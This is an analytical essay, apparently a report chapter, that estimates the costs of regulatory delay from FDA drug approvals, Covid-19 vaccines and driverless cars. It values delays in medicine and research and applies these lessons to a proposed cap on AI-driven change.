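In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Tomas Philipson and co-authors estimated that faster access to drugs under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act was worth $18 billion to $31 billion to patients and firms together, or the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. As an extreme upper limit, they put the harm from drugs that the FDA approved under the act and later withdrew at 56,000 life-years.

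Philipson and his co-authors estimated the larger number from drug sales, rather than by counting the years patients lived, and then converted dollars into life-years. Both ends of their range imply a value of $100,000 per life-year, while the US health department now uses $611,000. At that value, and allowing for inflation of roughly 70% since the mid-2000s, the same gain would equal about 50,000 to 86,000 life-years, which is no longer clearly more than the worst-case loss of 56,000. The true loss was probably well below that, so faster review may still have been worth it, but the wide margin in the original result comes partly from the dollar value placed on a life-year.

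Researchers disagree about whether faster review made drugs less safe. Several studies found no more withdrawals after the 1992 act than before, but this is weak evidence because the FDA withdraws so few drugs that a real increase would be hard to see. Reports of side effects are more common, but studies of them also conflict. Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang found no link between review speed and harmful reactions, while the economist Mary Olson found in a series of papers that drugs with faster reviews had more harmful reactions.

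*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a legal deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later needing the FDA's most serious warning. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and the estimates are imprecise. Still, the pattern suggests that rushing the last few weeks of a review may do more harm than a short review in itself.

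The lag later reversed. Downing and colleagues (2012), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared approvals from 2001 through 2010. Of 190 new medicines approved in both the United States and Europe, 121 reached the United States first. Firms still had to prove that their drugs worked, so the 1962 standard can't have been the only cause of the earlier lag. A shortage of reviewers, which the fees relieved, also contributed.

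The United States learned from other countries' accidents with thalidomide, but a country that approves drugs first cannot learn this way. *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag* (Olson, 2013) examines what the move to earlier approval means for drug safety.

### Drugs that firms never develop

Economists estimate drug loss from the behavior of firms, because nobody can count the patients who would have taken a drug that doesn't exist. Rising development costs suggest some loss, since firms respond by dropping their least profitable projects first, including rare-disease drugs whose sales would never repay the cost of approval. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* reports that the cost of developing one approved drug rose from $179 million in the 1970s to $413 million in the 1980s, adjusted for inflation.

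*Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D* (Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues, 2019) examines the effect of review time alone on drug development. It compares how long the FDA took to approve each of 171 drugs between 1999 and 2005 with the number of drugs that firms were developing for each disease in 2006. Disease categories where past reviews had taken about three months longer had, on average, one fewer drug in development. Reviews averaged 466 days, and the average disease category had about nine drugs in development.

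This is a correlation, and it looks too large to be purely an effect of delay. A doubling of review time was associated with six fewer drugs, or two-thirds of the average for a category. Firms seem unlikely to abandon that many projects over an extra 15 months at the end of a process that takes a decade or more. A difficult disease could lead both to long reviews and to few attempts at a cure. Chorniy and colleagues tried to adjust for difficulty using the number of pages in the FDA's review documents, but they accept that the adjustment is imperfect. An earlier study of seven companies, with only nine data points, found a much smaller response, with a 10% cut in approval times raising research spending by 0.9 to 1.7%.

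An analyst of an AI cap would face the same difficulty, because projects that firms give up because of the cap leave little trace, whereas delayed products eventually appear and can be counted. Reporting the loss from abandoned projects as a range starting at zero is more honest than giving a single figure.

### The two kinds of error

A regulator can approve a bad drug or hold back a good one. Statisticians call the first a **type I error** and the second a **type II error**. For a given amount of evidence, making one less likely makes the other more likely, so the right balance depends on how much harm each error does.

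Regulators have reasons to fear approving a bad drug more than delaying a good one. When a bad drug kills people, journalists find the victims and legislators ask who approved it. In 1982, the arthritis drug Oraflex, which the FDA had reviewed on a fast track, killed 11 Americans before it left the market, and critics called for stricter rules. People who die because a good drug came late usually don't know that it could have saved them. Alex Tabarrok, an economist who has long criticised the FDA, says they lie in an "invisible graveyard". *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, argues that this imbalance biases decisions towards delay.

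The bias can change, because the victims of delay can organise. In October 1988, AIDS activists demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters and chanted "No more deaths!", according to Econlib. They knew that they were ill and which drugs they were waiting for, so they could protest in a way that people who will fall ill in ten years can't.

Statistics offers a way to set the balance openly. The usual standard for a drug trial allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does nothing. Take 200 candidate drugs, of which half work, and a trial large enough to detect a working drug 80% of the time at that standard. Loosening the standard gives these results:

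| Chance of approving a useless drug | Useless drugs approved | Good drugs rejected | Lives lost if each rejected good drug costs 10 lives and each approved useless drug costs 1 | Lives lost if the costs are the other way round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.5 | 20 | 203 | 45 |
| 10% | 10 | 6.4 | 74 | 106 |
| 20% | 20 | 2.5 | 45 | 203 |

The strict standard works best when a bad approval does more harm than a mistaken rejection. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, compare these harms for 25 of the most lethal diseases, using data on the burden of each disease. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and has few treatments, they find that the best standard is between 23.9 and 27.8%, about ten times looser than the usual one. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it is between 1.2 and 1.5%, stricter than the usual standard.

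They found that one threshold for every disease is too strict for some patients and too lax for others, so the FDA is not simply too cautious. A cap that required the same amount of checking for every AI-driven change would have the same fault.

### The claim of 102 million deaths

Mike P. Sinn, who wants patients to get new drugs through trials in ordinary care right after the first safety tests, arrives at a much larger number. In a study of the 1962 amendments, he estimates that 102 million people (range 37 million to 214 million) died between 1962 and 2024 while waiting for drugs that the FDA later approved. He adds 416 million future deaths because he expects the amendments to delay the end of disease.

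Both numbers assume a delay of 8.2 years, the whole period from the end of the first safety tests to approval. Sinn treats all of it as avoidable, but firms spend most of it finding out whether the drug works. Paul and colleagues, whose drug pipeline is the source of the delay estimates for medicine above, assumed that 34% of drugs pass the mid-stage trials, 70% the late-stage trials and 91% the final review, so only about one in five drugs that pass the first safety tests reaches patients. Without the trials, patients would have had the one good drug earlier, along with four that failed and no reliable way to tell them apart. Sinn would replace the trials with data from patients in ordinary care, but collecting that data also takes time, and only the time saved counts as avoidable delay. If that were one year instead of 8.2, the 102 million would shrink to about 12 million.

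His second large assumption is that FDA delays caused deaths worldwide. His 102 million deaths come to about 2 million per decade for each year of delay, compared with Gieringer's 37,000 to 76,000 in the United States. The world has more than 20 times as many people as the United States, so the two rates per person differ by less than a factor of three. Sinn's total is so large mainly because he counts 8.2 years of delay and the whole world. But other countries have their own regulators, and many patients in poor countries got new drugs only when cheap copies appeared, regardless of when the FDA had approved the originals.

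Sinn calculates future deaths in a companion paper, *Ubiquitous Pragmatic Trial Impact Analysis*, by multiplying 8.2 years by 150,000 deaths a day and 338 days a year, which gives 416 million. He uses 338 days, or 92.6% of a year, because he assumes that medicine will eventually be able to prevent 92.6% of deaths from disease. The 150,000 deaths a day come to about 55 million a year, nearly everyone who dies. The total therefore includes almost every death in the world for eight years, on the assumption that drugs will one day prevent them and that the trials delay all of those drugs equally.

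Sinn also makes an addition error. In his summary, he attributes the loss of 7.94 billion years of healthy life to past and future deaths together. In the companion paper, he gets the same figure from the 416 million future deaths alone, by multiplying them by 17 lost years each and adding a smaller amount for illness. The total in the summary therefore leaves out the past deaths.

How much trial time counts as delay is also under debate in Washington. According to Fox Business' *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long*, a free-market group published a report in June 2026, with Philipson as its economist, that valued cutting one year from the process at more than $10 trillion. Philipson told Fox News that most of the time goes to trials of effectiveness. Within weeks, the FDA issued draft guidance under which one good late-stage trial, with supporting evidence, will generally be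 enough. The change shortens the wait but also reduces the evidence, and its effect on patients depends on how many drugs a second trial would have shown to be ineffective.

### What carries over to an AI cap

The same calculation can be applied to a cap on AI-driven change, with the same pitfalls. An analyst has to ask when the delay began, how fast people would have adopted the product, and how many AI-made products would have failed if nobody had checked them. The count should include only the checking time that a better method could save without losing information. The reversal of the drug lag suggests also asking how many reviewers a cap would have, since a rule that looks slow may work quickly with enough of them.

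Delay can also push people towards untested remedies. Mulligan argues that patients often turn to these when they can't get an approved medicine, and that studies of the FDA leave out the resulting harm. A cap on licensed AI systems could similarly drive some users to unlicensed ones.

Regulators' fear of visible accidents probably carries over to ordinary AI failures. If a faulty hospital program killed 11 patients, the officials who approved it would have to explain themselves, while patients who died waiting for a better program would go unnoticed. A cap might therefore become stricter over time than its designers intended. The fear gives less protection against an AI catastrophe, because the victims of a catastrophe are as hypothetical in advance as the victims of delay, and there might be nobody left to hold the officials who allowed it accountable.

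The comparison of harms applies least well to AI. The worst accident on Gieringer's list, thalidomide, had about 10,000 victims. Doctors noticed the pattern, governments stopped sales, and the rest of the world learned from it. An AI catastrophe might leave nobody able to withdraw the product or learn from the result. A rule that lowered the chance of AI killing all 8 billion people by one in 100,000 would save 80,000 lives on average, which is within Gieringer's range for a decade of drug delay. His record of 11 accidents in 30 years doesn't help determine whether a cap would lower the chance by that much.

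Drugs and AI also differ in whether the people at risk have consented. Gieringer wanted to replace mandatory approval with clear warnings, so that patients could choose to take the risk of an untested drug. He made a possible exception for antibiotics, because overuse breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. An AI system that might escape its makers' control poses a similar but far greater danger, because it could harm people who never agreed to use it.

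The record of drug approval delays is a closer match for products like an AI-designed booking program or a new tax form. Mistakes in these products hurt the users, who can complain, and the firm can restore the old version. A cap that applied mostly to such products would do harm much like that of the drug lag while doing little to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

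## What Covid-19 vaccines and driverless cars show about delay

Estimates of deaths from slow drug approval depend on a guess about when each drug could have arrived. Estimating the effects of delay takes less guesswork for Covid-19 vaccines and driverless cars, because the main steps towards the vaccines have public dates, and driverless cars share the streets with human drivers, whose crashes the police record.

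### From design to authorisation in 340 days

Moderna's vaccine uses mRNA, a molecule that gives cells instructions for making a harmless piece of the virus. Mulligan gives the dates of the main steps in the vaccine's development in *Peltzman Revisited*.

| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January | Moderna settles the mRNA sequence | – |
| 7 February | Moderna makes its first batch for trials | 25 |
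| 16 March | The first volunteer receives a dose | 38 |
| 18 December | The FDA authorises emergency use | 277 |

Trials, mass production and review took 277 of the 340 days, or 81%. If an AI system had made the first batch on the day Moderna finished the design, the vaccine would have arrived at most 25 days sooner.

Vaccine trials are hard to speed up because researchers have to wait until enough unvaccinated volunteers have caught the disease, but other work can go on during the trials. Operation Warp Speed, a $20 billion federal program that began in April 2020, supported research and mass production and ordered doses in advance. A firm that makes millions of doses before it has trial results may have to throw them all away, and the program moved much of that risk to taxpayers. By the end of December, 20 days after the FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine, manufacturers had made and distributed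 at least 14 million doses.

Suppose those doses took three months to make. If the firms had waited for authorisation before starting, the first injections would have come in March 2021, and nobody would have known any more about the vaccines' safety. A cap on AI-driven change could likewise let AI systems prepare later steps at full speed while people check the earlier ones, as long as nobody uses the results before the checks are finished.

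Few experts expected the vaccines so soon. In March 2020 the director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases told the Senate that a vaccine would take at least a year to a year and a half, largely because he thought FDA approval needed a year or more. The drug makers' trade association called 12 to 18 months the best case. How fast people can check something evidently depends on money, priority and the order of the steps. Analysts who assume that checks under a cap will take as long as past ones may overstate the delay.

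### How much of the wait was avoidable?

The claim that slow authorisation killed 100,000 Americans assumes that the process lost six to eight weeks and that vaccination could have started by the end of October. Hot Air's *How many Americans died because the FDA delayed the COVID vaccines* (2022) quotes a reply from a journalist who reported a book on the vaccine race. He argued that the FDA could hardly have cut its review by more than a week, which is what Britain managed, because no regulator had authorised an mRNA vaccine before. He added that nobody knows how many doses Pfizer could have supplied by the end of October.

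The two sides agree that earlier vaccination would have saved lives, but their estimates of the avoidable delay differ by a factor of six to eight. Mulligan assumes 500,000 Covid-19 deaths a year in the United States and a vaccine that prevents 90% of them. A week's delay would then cause at most about 8,700 deaths, and a delay of six to eight weeks would cause 52,000 to 69,000. A toll of 100,000 deaths would require enough doses to protect nearly everyone and a death rate well above the yearly average, which is possible in a bad winter.

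### Mulligan's price for a six-month delay

A pandemic also causes losses when people stay at home, so counting deaths misses much of what an earlier vaccine is worth. Mulligan's model starts from the activities that expose people to infection, such as work, school and travel. Call the amount of exposure *E*, its economic benefit *U(E)* and the health cost of each unit of exposure *t*. Then

*net benefit of activity = U(E) − tE*

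A vaccine lowers *t*. If people don't change their behaviour, its value is just the drop in *t* multiplied by *E*. Mulligan calls this the envelope method and applies it to an assumed six-month delay:

*0.5 years × 500,000 deaths a year × 90% × $2.1 million per death = $0.47 trillion*

Mulligan's $2.1 million per death is much lower than the official values of a statistical life because most people who died were old or ill. He starts from $9.8 million and multiplies by 4.1/19.1, the healthy life-years the victims had left divided by the population average. The health department's $611,000 per life-year would give a similar figure, about $2.5 million per death. Using the department's full $14.1 million for each death would raise the estimated cost of the delay to about $3.2 trillion.

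But people go out more when a vaccine arrives, which brings economic benefits and some additional infections. Mulligan's second method, the excess burden method, counts both. His earlier paper, *Economic Activity and the Value of Medical Innovation during a Pandemic* (Mulligan, 2021), estimated that a full shutdown of nonessential activity costs almost $18,000 per household per quarter before any health costs. He puts the national cost at $4.3 trillion per six months, with private production down by 25.4%.

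He then assumes that a vaccine would restore 3, 5 or 10% of private production and cut deaths by a third, a half or two-thirds. The benefit of getting it six months earlier ranges from $0.68 trillion to $2.05 trillion. In the middle case it is $1.11 trillion, of which $0.85 trillion comes from the return to normal activity. This exceeds the envelope estimate, and he suggests that one of his inputs may be wrong or that people may have restricted their lives more than a value of $2.1 million per death would justify.

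Mulligan chose a six-month delay for illustration and invites readers to rescale the result. Rescaling is important because the avoidable delay may have been much shorter.

| Avoidable delay | Cost counting deaths only | Cost including lost activity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $18 billion | $26 billion to $79 billion |
| 6 to 8 weeks | $110 billion to $145 billion | $160 billion to $630 billion |
| 6 months | $470 billion | $680 billion to $2,050 billion |

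Getting a vaccine even one week sooner is worth about as much as the budget of Operation Warp Speed. This supports spending money to overlap steps, but it doesn't show that regulators should have dropped any. All of these figures assume a vaccine that works, which people only learned from the trials. Drugs that have passed their first safety tests succeed roughly one time in five. For a vaccine candidate with those odds, the expected cost of a six-month delay would be about $0.22 trillion in Mulligan's middle case, before subtracting any harm from the four in five that fail.

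Speed can still be worth some loss of quality. A 2019 White House report concluded that faster vaccine production would do more to reduce infections in a pandemic than a more effective vaccine. For example, if 500,000 people would die at a steady rate over a year without a vaccine, one that prevents 60% of deaths and is available from the start saves 300,000 lives, while one that prevents 90% but arrives after six months saves 225,000.

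### Remedies that nobody had to test

Mulligan's argument that delay pushes people towards untested remedies also applies to vaccines. He counts everything people do to avoid infection as a substitute for a vaccine, including closing schools and skipping medical appointments. The FDA has no authority over these measures, so nobody had to prove them safe or effective. One survey he cites found that 20% of adults skipped or delayed appointments for serious health problems. One study found that maths scores fell by 14.2 percentage points, and that full in-person teaching reduced the loss by 10.1 points compared with hybrid or remote teaching.

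Mulligan argues that school closures did little to slow infection, which makes them look like a very bad substitute for vaccines. The harm from closures counts as a result of vaccine delay only if an earlier vaccine would have reopened the schools. Many districts did make reopening depend on vaccinating teachers. But most states closed their schools on 16 March 2020, the day Moderna's first volunteer received a dose, and no approval process could have prevented that. Only closures during the weeks of avoidable delay count, and Mulligan's excess burden estimate already includes them as lost activity, so adding them separately would count them twice.

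### RAND's model of driverless cars

In *The Enemy of Good*, a report for the RAND research institute, Kalra and Groves (2017) estimated how many lives would be lost by waiting for safer driverless cars. They compared allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer, under 500 sets of assumptions about how fast people buy the cars, how fast the cars improve and how human driving changes. In the long term, allowing the cars earlier did not lead to more deaths than waiting in any of these scenarios. In the worst case, waiting led to more than half a million extra deaths.

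RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the scenarios for the United States.

| | Launch when slightly safer | Launch when nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Year when the cars drive 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Slightly safer driverless cars would save few lives at first. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If driverless cars covered 5% of miles and were 10% safer, they would save about 185 people a year. At 80% of miles and 90% safer, they would save about 26,600. Launching early saves lives mainly because the cars become both common and much safer sooner. In the model, they get safer by learning from the miles they drive, and buyers take decades to replace their old cars.

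The result therefore depends heavily on how much the cars have to learn on public roads. If engineers could make them just as safe with simulations and small test fleets, an early launch would bring fewer gains. The assumption is plausible, but the model doesn't test it. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving company, and says he had no influence on the report.

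Kalra herself warns that a public backlash after one crash could halt the driverless car industry, which might cause the greatest loss of life. She thinks the right safety threshold is probably somewhere between slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect.

### What driverless cars' crashes show

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The latest peer-reviewed study of its crashes, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles without a driver, up to January 2025. The study comes from Waymo and compares its cars with human drivers in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, and significantly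 fewer with serious injuries. They had 96% fewer intersection crashes with a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87 to 99%). The cars did not do significantly worse than people in any of the 11 types of crash.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund, reached a similar result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Until a rule change in June 2025, self-driving firms had to report even trivial bumps, while people often don't report real crashes. The researchers therefore read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. On that test, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate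 of 4.06. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

This study is a preprint and includes only 64 Waymo crashes. That is enough to support the large overall difference, but not some of the more detailed results. Waymo's cars hit the car in front 91% less often than people did, but that figure comes from two crashes. In Austin, where the cars had driven little, their crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers.

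The estimated safety benefit also depends on the human crash rate used for comparison. For the San Francisco area, Teoh and colleagues give human drivers 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's safety page lists 6.71, about five times as many. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's cars do better than human drivers on either baseline, but the estimated number of injuries they prevent is much higher on Waymo's.

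Empty cars explain another part of the gap, since a taxi on its way to pick somebody up has nobody inside to hurt. The preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined crashes that led to a significant injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Somebody was hurt in 66% of those involving human-driven vehicles and 28% of those involving driverless ones. The driverless figure was 44% when the car had a passenger, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between 66% and 28%.

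Crash counts also miss some harms. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) points to Waymo cars that parked in bike lanes, passed school buses or blocked emergency vehicles. It also cites a report that Waymo cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars, which adds traffic.

### Evidence that only deployment can produce

Fatal crashes are so rare that it takes a great many miles to measure how often they happen. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Waymo's cars had none in 50 million miles, but drivers as safe as the average person would also have had none about a third of the time. A fleet would have to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to provide good statistical evidence that it was safer than human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and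 night at 25 miles an hour would need about six years to cover that distance.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than its human benchmark, a 95% reduction. These are the company's own figures and have not been peer reviewed. No test program of ordinary size could have produced comparable figures, so a rule that forbids deployment until such evidence exists may prevent anyone from collecting it.

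But deployment produces usable evidence only if operators publish it. Firms must report crashes to the federal government but not mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says other companies don't volunteer their figures as Waymo does, so nobody outside those companies can calculate how often their cars crash. The institute's president says the current system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

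Checking the reports by hand is another limit. Teoh and colleagues call their method of reading every report unsustainable as fleets grow. Jang used an AI model to sort the reports, and it classified the type of crash correctly 74% of the time. In 26 crashes, the record of where the vehicles touched showed that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. Jang attributes this to the operators' wording, which the model tended to follow. Checking reports by machine is faster, but it could favor the companies that write them.

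### A person at the wheel

A rule that requires a human driver on board is the closest equivalent on the roads to a human-pace cap. In 2017, RAND described developers' fleets as small, with trained safety drivers at the wheel, so the cars gathered experience slowly. At the time, California was preparing to allow tests with no one on board from as early as June 2018, and by 2022 Waymo was running driverless cars in San Francisco.

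At an illustrative 20 miles an hour, keeping a person at the wheel for Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have taken about 13.6 million hours of work, or nearly 6,800 full-time working years. If that expense had kept the cars off the road, people would have driven most of those miles. Over the full distance, human drivers would have had about 330 more crashes with injuries at Teoh and colleagues' rates, or 841 more by Waymo's own benchmark. The loss would have been smaller under a rule that still let the cars run with a person on board.

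It's also unclear how much safety the person adds. IIHS warns that drivers can lose attention because supervising a partly automated car is monotonous, and that many trust the systems too much. A company could comply with the rule even if the person at the wheel noticed very little.

A law that called for "a human operator" without defining the job could mean either a remote worker who steers the car or one who only gives it advice. The federal data don't distinguish between the two. Cruise, the driverless taxi company that General Motors owned, reported its cars as having remote operators, while Waymo reported no operator.

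### Why both cases may flatter speed

When these technologies failed, the failures were local and people noticed them quickly. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged a woman 20 feet after a human-driven car had hit her. Cruise took its driverless cars off public roads, and both companies' driverless programs eventually ended. An opinion piece from the Cato Institute describes how US regulators recommended pausing the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over the risk of blood clots, and argues that the pause itself put more people at risk of Covid-19. Either way, regulators could still stop the vaccine's use, and other vaccines were available.

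We also know in hindsight that both cases succeeded. The vaccines worked, and Waymo is the company that lasted and published its mileage. A fair test of fast deployment would include the vaccine candidates that failed and the driverless companies that closed. Cruise and Uber belong in that test, but without their mileage we can't compare their crash rates with those of human drivers.

Driverless cars crash one at a time, and engineers learn something from each crash that applies to the next. Deployment produces evidence because failures repeat, and the same would be true of AI systems that book appointments or fill in tax forms. But an AI catastrophe could happen only once, so deployment can provide a warning only if smaller failures come first and resemble the catastrophe closely enough.

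## How to value a year's delay in medicine and science

Mulligan could estimate the cost of a late vaccine because he knew what the vaccine did. Most of the medicines and discoveries that a cap on AI would delay don't exist yet, so an analyst can instead calculate the loss from economists' overall estimates of what longer life is worth and what a year of research adds to income.

### A late benefit and a lost one

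Let *V* be the value of a benefit on the day it arrives, with all its later years already discounted to that day. If it arrives after *a* years at full pace and after *b* years under the cap, and *r* is the discount rate, then

*cost of delay = V × [1/(1 + r)ᵃ − 1/(1 + r)ᵇ]*

If a benefit worth *V* is ready today and the cap delays it by one year, discounting at 3% a year reduces its value by 1 − 1/1.03, or 2.9% of *V*. A five-year delay loses 14% of *V* and a ten-year delay 26%. Losing the benefit permanently means losing all of *V*, which is 34 times the loss from a one-year delay.

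The discount rate has little effect on the cost of a year's delay. Suppose a treatment yields $30 billion of benefits a year for ever. That stream is worth $1 trillion at 3% and only $429 billion at 7%, but a year's delay costs $29 billion at the lower rate and $28 billion at the higher one, which is about one year's benefit in both cases.

The formula assumes that the cap delays a benefit without otherwise changing it. If a firm abandons a drug because of the wait, and nobody else develops it, patients lose all of *V*. Mistaking delayed drugs for lost ones can therefore make an estimate 34 times too high, and the reverse mistake can make it 34 times too low.

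### What longer life is worth

The economists Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel developed the usual way of finding *V* for medicine in *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006). They first value a single year of one person's life by adding the enjoyment the person gets from spending and free time, converted into money, to whatever the person earns beyond what they spend. Someone who gets enjoyment worth $150,000, earns $60,000 and spends $50,000 has a year worth $160,000. Because free time counts, the value of a whole life is well above lifetime earnings.

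The next step is to estimate how much a medical advance changes a person's chance of being alive in each future year. Suppose a treatment raises a 50-year-old's chance of being alive at 80 from 60% to 61%, and a year of life at 80 is worth $150,000. The gain for that year is $1,500, or $618 today when discounted at 3% a year. The sum of these gains over all future years is the person's **willingness to pay**, the most they would give up to get the benefit. *V* is the sum of everyone's willingness to pay, including that of people not yet born.

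By this method, the rise in life expectancy after 1900 was worth over $1.2 million to the representative American in 2000. The gains after 1970 added about $3.2 trillion a year to national wealth, equal to about half of GDP. A 1% fall in cancer deaths would be worth $500 billion. These figures are two decades old, and people would probably pay more for the same gains today.

A year's delay in that 1% fall in cancer deaths costs about $15 billion at a 3% discount rate. Suppose AI leads to drugs that cut cancer deaths by 10%, worth about $5 trillion if the value rises in proportion. If AI speeds up only the discovery stage, then with the drug-development times in Paul and colleagues' pipeline, the drugs arrive after 9.5 years at full pace and 11.3 years under a cap, and the delay costs $196 billion. If full pace also shortens trials, the drugs arrive after 6.8 years without the cap, and the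 delay costs $509 billion.

### Slower ageing

Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021), in *The economic value of targeting aging*, extended Murphy and Topel's method to treatments that slow ageing itself. They set the average value of a statistical life at $11.5 million and estimated what Americans would pay for three improvements: a longer life in which health declines as fast as before, better health with no change in lifespan, and slower ageing, which brings both.

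| Age today | One more year of life, health declining as now | One more year of good health, same lifespan | Slower ageing that adds one year of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $141,500 | $328,500 | $262,600 |
| 40 | $199,400 | $429,700 | $333,900 |
| 60 | $257,700 | $536,900 | $378,500 |
| 80 | $288,100 | $653,800 | $380,200 |

Older people would pay more because they are more likely to live long enough to benefit, and would benefit sooner. Slowing ageing also avoids the problem that patients cured of one disease soon get another. The review *Extracellular Matrix Dynamics as an Emerging yet Understudied Hallmark of Aging* cites a projection that ending cancer would add only about 2.2 years to the average lifespan.

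Scott and colleagues value slower ageing that adds one year to American life expectancy at $37.6 trillion. People alive in 2017 would get $29.7 trillion of that, and people not yet born the rest. The cost of getting it one year later at 3% is

*$37.6 trillion − $37.6 trillion/1.03 = $37.6 trillion − $36.5 trillion = $1.1 trillion*

That is about $3,300 per American, if the benefit would be worth as much next year as this year. This assumption is reasonable because Scott and colleagues value a similar improvement in 2050 at $36.9 trillion.

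Scott and colleagues value a slowdown in aging that adds ten years to US life expectancy at $366.8 trillion. Delaying it by a year would cost $10.7 trillion at a 3% interest rate, or $7.2 trillion at the 2% rate they use. The lower figure is about a third of US GDP in 2019.

Losses vary widely from person to person around the $3,300 average. In the model, an 80-year-old has about a 6% chance of dying within the year and so getting nothing from a treatment that comes a year late. With that risk and discounting included, the wait costs the average 80-year-old about 9% of the treatment's value, or $34,000. A 20-year-old, who will almost certainly survive the year, loses at most $7,600.

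These totals are very uncertain. An earlier study led by the economist Dana Goldman valued a 2.2-year gain in life expectancy at $7.1 trillion, whereas Scott and colleagues valued a two-year gain at $75.0 trillion. Their estimate falls to $21 trillion when they adjust for the different discount rate and value of life and count only people over 50. They attribute the remaining gap to Goldman's assumption that the improvement comes gradually. A year's delay costs about $0.2 trillion, $2.2 trillion or $0.6 trillion on these three totals, respectively. A review of ageing drugs, *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*, treats the disagreement as a sign of how hard such predictions are. Both studies nevertheless find that slowing ageing is worth far more than curing a single major disease.

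It is also unclear whether a suitable drug exists. Scott and colleagues use the diabetes drug metformin as their test case. They took its effects from a study of 41,204 diabetic men with an average age of 75, and they say that large trials still have to confirm them. The effect might be much smaller in people without diabetes. If uncapped research had a one-in-ten chance of producing a drug that adds a year of life, and the cap would delay that drug by a year, the expected cost of the delay would be $110 billion instead of $1.1 trillion.

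### Research stopped for one year

GDP statistics largely miss the value of living longer, so lost income has to be estimated separately from lost years of life. In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Jones and Summers (2020) imagine a country that stops all research for one year, then resumes it exactly as planned. It reaches every later level of productivity a year late. If research normally raises output per person by a share *g* each year, output per person is lower by *g* in every later year.

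A loss of *g* a year for ever has a present value of *g/r*, because a fund of that size, invested at the rate *r*, would pay out *g* each year. In return, the country saves one year's research spending, *x*, which is a share *x/y* of its output *y*. The return to research is the loss it prevents divided by what it costs:

*return = (g/r) / (x/y)*

For the United States, Jones and Summers use growth of 1.8% a year, a discount rate of 5% and research spending of 2.7% of GDP. By going a year without research, the country would lose 36% of a year's GDP and save 2.7%, so each dollar of research brings $13.30 in benefits. The benefit is $9.50 at a discount rate of 7% and $66.70 at 1%.

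The method doesn't require tracing which invention led to which product. The spending total includes failed projects, and whatever firms gain by copying or displacing each other cancels out in the total for the whole economy. But the method attributes all growth in output per person to research, and it treats the benefits as immediate. Jones and Summers correct for both simplifications.

By one estimate, the average lag between research and its benefits is 6.5 years, based on weighting three years for product development, six for applied research and 20 for basic research. Many new ideas are also useful only once firms buy equipment that contains them, so the costs should include that equipment. Some growth may need no investment, though. At an ironworks in Horndal, Sweden, productivity rose for years without formal investment, apparently because the workers got better at their jobs.

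| Correction | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|
| None | $13.30 |
| Benefits lag by 6.5 years | $9.60 |
| Benefits lag by 20 years | $4.90 |
| Cost of new equipment included | $4.00 to $5.30 |
| Fullest equipment cost included, and half of growth needs no investment | $2.00 |

Other corrections raise the return. Official statistics may understate how much products improve, people in other countries benefit too, and better health mostly doesn't appear in GDP.

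Applying this to a cap requires two changes. First, a cap does not save the research budget, and probably adds to it, because people have to be paid to check the work, so the relevant figure is the loss, *g/r*, and not the ratio. Second, a cap slows only what AI adds, while ordinary research continues. Suppose full pace would double productivity growth from 1.8% to 3.6%, and the cap would allow half of the increase. After one year under the cap, output would be about 0.9% lower than at full pace. That gap would cost 18% of a year's GDP if it never closed, or 7% if the economy caught up after ten years.

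Whether the gap closes therefore matters as much as how fast AI speeds up research. The hypothetical country in Jones and Summers never catches up, because it does the same projects in the same order a year late. After a cap ends, laboratories might work through their backlog faster than they could have made the discoveries originally. Nobody has measured how quickly that would happen.

### Counting the dangers of science as well

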